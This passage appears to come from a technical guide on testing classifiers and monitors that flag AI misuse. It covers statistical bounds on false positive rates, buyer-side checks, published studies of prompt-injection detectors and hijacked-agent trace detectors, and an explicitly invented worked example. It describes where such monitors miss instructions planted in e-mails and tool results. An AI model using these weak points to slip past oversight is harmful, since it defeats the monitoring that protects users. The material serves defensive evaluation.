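The formula given earlier for the number of harmless tasks needed to set a threshold also works for tests. If $n$ independent harmless examples produce no false alarms, the highest FPR that is still plausible with 95% confidence is

$$F_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

A classifier that raises no false alarms in 3,000 examples therefore probably has an FPR no higher than about 0.1%. The word-count detector that Abbasi and colleagues trained flagged none of 825 harmless sessions, but its FPR could still be as high as 0.4%.

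A few false alarms make the required test much larger:

| False alarms in the test | Harmless examples needed to show FPR ≤ 1% | Harmless examples needed to show FPR ≤ 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 300 | about 3,000 |
| 1 | about 470 | about 4,700 |
| 3 | about 780 | about 7,800 |
| 10 | about 1,700 | about 17,000 |

These numbers assume independent examples. Suppose the 3,000 responses come from 300 conversations with ten responses each. Responses in the same conversation share a topic and a style, so a classifier that handles one correctly will probably handle the others correctly too. A common approximation for the number of independent examples is

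$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho},$$

where $m$ is the number of examples per group and $\rho$ is the correlation between results in the same group. With $\rho=0.5$, the 3,000 responses count as about 545, and the upper limit on the FPR rises to 0.55%. With $\rho=1$, they count as 300, and the limit is 1%. A test without false alarms provides no way to estimate $\rho$, so the cautious choice is to count conversations. Abbasi and colleagues calculated their uncertainty ranges for AgentDojo by resampling 117 groups of runs with the same task instead of the 2,686 individual runs.

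The margin of error for measured recall depends on the number of harmful examples in the test. For a measured recall of 80%, it is about 8 points with 100 independent harmful examples and 4 points with 400.

### What a buyer can test

A developer who can retrain the classifier can carry out all ten steps. The buyer of a finished classifier usually can't audit the training data, hold out datasets, draw learning curves or retrain without a feature, but can ask the vendor for the results of those tests, a list of training sources and notice before each update.

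The buyer can do the other steps with only the finished product. It can collect private examples, rewrite responses in other styles, hide tool names from a trace detector, and measure the false positive rate (FPR) on its own traffic. If misuse is rare, people only need to read the flagged items to estimate the FPR, because counting the few harmful unflagged items as harmless barely changes the estimate.

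Even a small test can expose an unsuitable classifier. A hundred harmless prompts and a hundred attacks would have been enough to notice the problems Fomin found in two released prompt-injection detectors. ProtectAI's detector flagged 4.2% of harmless prompts but caught only 8% of the instructions planted in e-mails, tool results and other data. Deepset's caught nearly all of these instructions but also flagged 82.4% of the harmless prompts.

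Some products let the buyer adjust the threshold. With an instructed LLM judge, the buyer can change the instructions, which also affects both kinds of error. Fomin gave Llama-3.1-8B four sets of instructions for judging prompts. Depending on the set, the model caught 11% to 93% of planted instructions, and its false positive rate ranged from 0.5% to 18.9%. The buyer should therefore use validation data to choose the instructions, just as they would to choose a threshold.

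The buyer also has to decide how to treat a judge's refusals to answer. Claude Sonnet 5.5 refused 174 times when Abbasi and colleagues used it to monitor AgentDojo runs. Its false positive rate was 3.8% with the refusals counted as alarms and 2.8% with them left out.

A buyer without labels can still control the review workload by adjusting the threshold to produce a chosen number of alarms, but this can't improve how well a detector ranks sessions. Abbasi and colleagues tried this with 200 unlabelled sessions from new domains. The behaviour-and-tools detector's average false positive rate fell to between 22% and 31%, from at least 50% in every domain. But in a similar test with 2% of sessions hijacked, the sequence model's recall fell to between 12% and 27%.

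### Two sets of published recommendations

Abbasi and colleagues make seven recommendations for testing trace detectors:

1. Report AUROC together with precision at a fixed threshold and a measure of precision across thresholds, for stated attack rates such as 1% to 10%.
2. Describe the harmless sessions behind each precision figure, and report the FPR for each kind of harmless session and recall for each attack pattern.
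3. Report what share of tool calls use familiar tools, and include a test with many new ones.
4. Set thresholds without test data and report how they perform on every test. If tools may be new, hide some tool names during training.
5. Include a simple baseline that reads the text, and vary features that an attacker controls, such as observation length.
6. When testing on a second benchmark, also train and test within that benchmark, and state how failed attacks are labelled.
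7. Test ready-made monitors in the same way, including their own rule for raising an alarm.

They also advise people who build benchmarks to vary the attack text and to use the same templates for hijacked and suspicious-looking harmless sessions.

For leave-one-dataset-out testing, Fomin recommends choosing datasets that cover different routes of attack and different formats, and training a classifier to identify each prompt's source as a check. Fomin gives no target accuracy for this source classifier. Low accuracy would suggest that the datasets are too similar for holding one out to make much difference. One would expect high accuracy from varied datasets, but it also means that a random split could reward a misuse classifier for recognising sources.

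Both studies recommend testing on unfamiliar sources and checking how much superficial features reveal, and both acknowledge that these tests don't measure resistance to adaptive attackers. The seven recommendations don't cover how to choose benchmarks, while Fomin's advice leaves out thresholds, prevalence and the mix of harmless examples. Neither study recommends an overlap audit, learning curves, a check of label quality or retesting after each model update, although Fomin did search the study's own datasets for duplicates.

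### When is a split too hard?

One objection to harder splits is that any classifier will fail if the split is hard enough. A tester could train a classifier on English chats, test it on Finnish poetry, and learn almost nothing about how well it will work in an English-language product.

A split is useful if it matches a change the company expects, such as new tools, a new language or a new model. Abbasi and colleagues acknowledge that removing every familiar tool is an extreme test. Their gradual version is more useful, because a company can look up the result for the share of new tools it expects. Even that result may not apply to other data. On AgentDrift, a detector that used tool features did worse than one that used only behaviour when all the tools were new, but this did not happen consistently when the team held out parts of AgentDojo.

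Reporting results on several splits, from mild to severe, shows how quickly performance falls. It also helps to write down the splits and the expected results in advance, so that testers can't keep trying new splits until one gives the failure or pass they want. Before running AlignmentCheck, Abbasi and colleagues predicted that its precision at a 2% attack rate would be below 50% on both benchmarks, even at the top of the uncertainty range. The prediction was right when AlignmentCheck used Llama, but wrong when it used Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AgentDojo, where the top of the range was 59%.

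A low score can also come from a faulty test. The proportions of harmful and harmless examples may have changed, or the labels may be wrong. To check the labels, two people can label a sample independently. If they agree on 95% of the examples and the classifier matches them on 65%, the classifier is failing at something people can do. If they agree on only 70%, the labels are too uncertain to show whether a classifier could do much better.

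Training a simple baseline on the new data can show whether the input contains enough information to classify it. The behaviour detector was only moderately good even when trained on AgentDojo, so its near-chance result after training on AgentDrift may partly reflect weak features. The word-count detector was nearly perfect when trained on AgentDojo, so its near-chance result after training on AgentDrift was a failure to transfer.

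### A complete report for an invented classifier

The classifier and results in this example are invented. The classifier reads each response together with the request and flags any that give usable help with fraud. The company screens 100,000 responses a day and can tolerate a false positive rate (FPR) of 0.2%.

The developer has labelled responses from six datasets, each with harmful and harmless examples. An audit found copies of 3% of the test responses in the training data, so the developer deleted the copies and retrained before running the tests. For each version of the classifier, the developer set the threshold using validation data from the training sources.

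The developer also collected 12,000 new harmless responses, each from a different user, and 400 new harmful ones, each to a different request. It used half of each set in a first test and the other half in a second.

| Test | AUROC | Recall | FPR | What the result permits the developer to conclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random split | 0.995 | 92% | 0.2% | The classifier works on new responses from familiar sources |
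| Split by request | 0.989 | 87% | 0.2% | Seeing other answers to the same requests had raised the score slightly |
| Held-out datasets, average | 0.941 | 63% | 0.9% | Much of the ranking carries over to new sources, but the threshold does not |
| Worst held-out dataset | 0.860 | 38% | 1.6% | This dataset needs a closer look |
| Held-out datasets, half the training examples | 0.939 | 62% | 0.9% | More examples from the same sources would probably not help |
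| Held-out datasets, length and formatting only | 0.640 | 4% | 0.9% | These features alone do not explain the classifier's score |
| Held-out datasets, retrained without formatting | 0.938 | 62% | 0.9% | The classifier does not need formatting for this task |
| Fresh data, original threshold | 0.957 | 65% | 0.35% | The classifier would raise too many false alarms |
| Fresh data, new threshold | 0.955 | 56% | 0.10% | The FPR is within the limit, but the classifier misses many harmful responses |

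Two people relabelled 300 responses from the dataset on which the classifier did worst. They agreed with each other on 96% of the responses but with the original labels on only 83%. After they corrected the rest of that test set, recall rose from 38% to 52%, compared with an average of 68% on the other five datasets. Poor labels therefore explain about half of the original 30-point gap, and the classifier is probably also worse at detecting this kind of fraud.

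In the first test on fresh data, the classifier flagged 21 of 6,000 harmless responses, which would mean about 350 false alarms a day. The developer then chose a higher threshold using a separate sample of live traffic. In the second test, the classifier flagged 6 of 6,000 harmless responses. With 95% confidence, the false positive rate is no higher than about 0.2%, which just meets the company's limit. The classifier caught 112 of the 200 harmful responses in that test, a recall of 56% with a margin of error of about 7 points.

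If one response in 1,000 is harmful, the classifier will flag about 156 responses a day, 56 of them correctly (a precision of 36%), and miss another 44 harmful ones. If only one in 10,000 is harmful, precision falls to about 5%.

These results support using the classifier to choose responses for human review. Using it to block responses automatically would stop about 100 harmless answers a day, even at the higher rate of misuse. The company also can't claim that the classifier catches 92% of fraud advice, because that figure applies only to the sources in the classifier's training data. To improve recall, the developer should look for new sources of fraud advice, particularly of the kind in the dataset where the classifier did worst.
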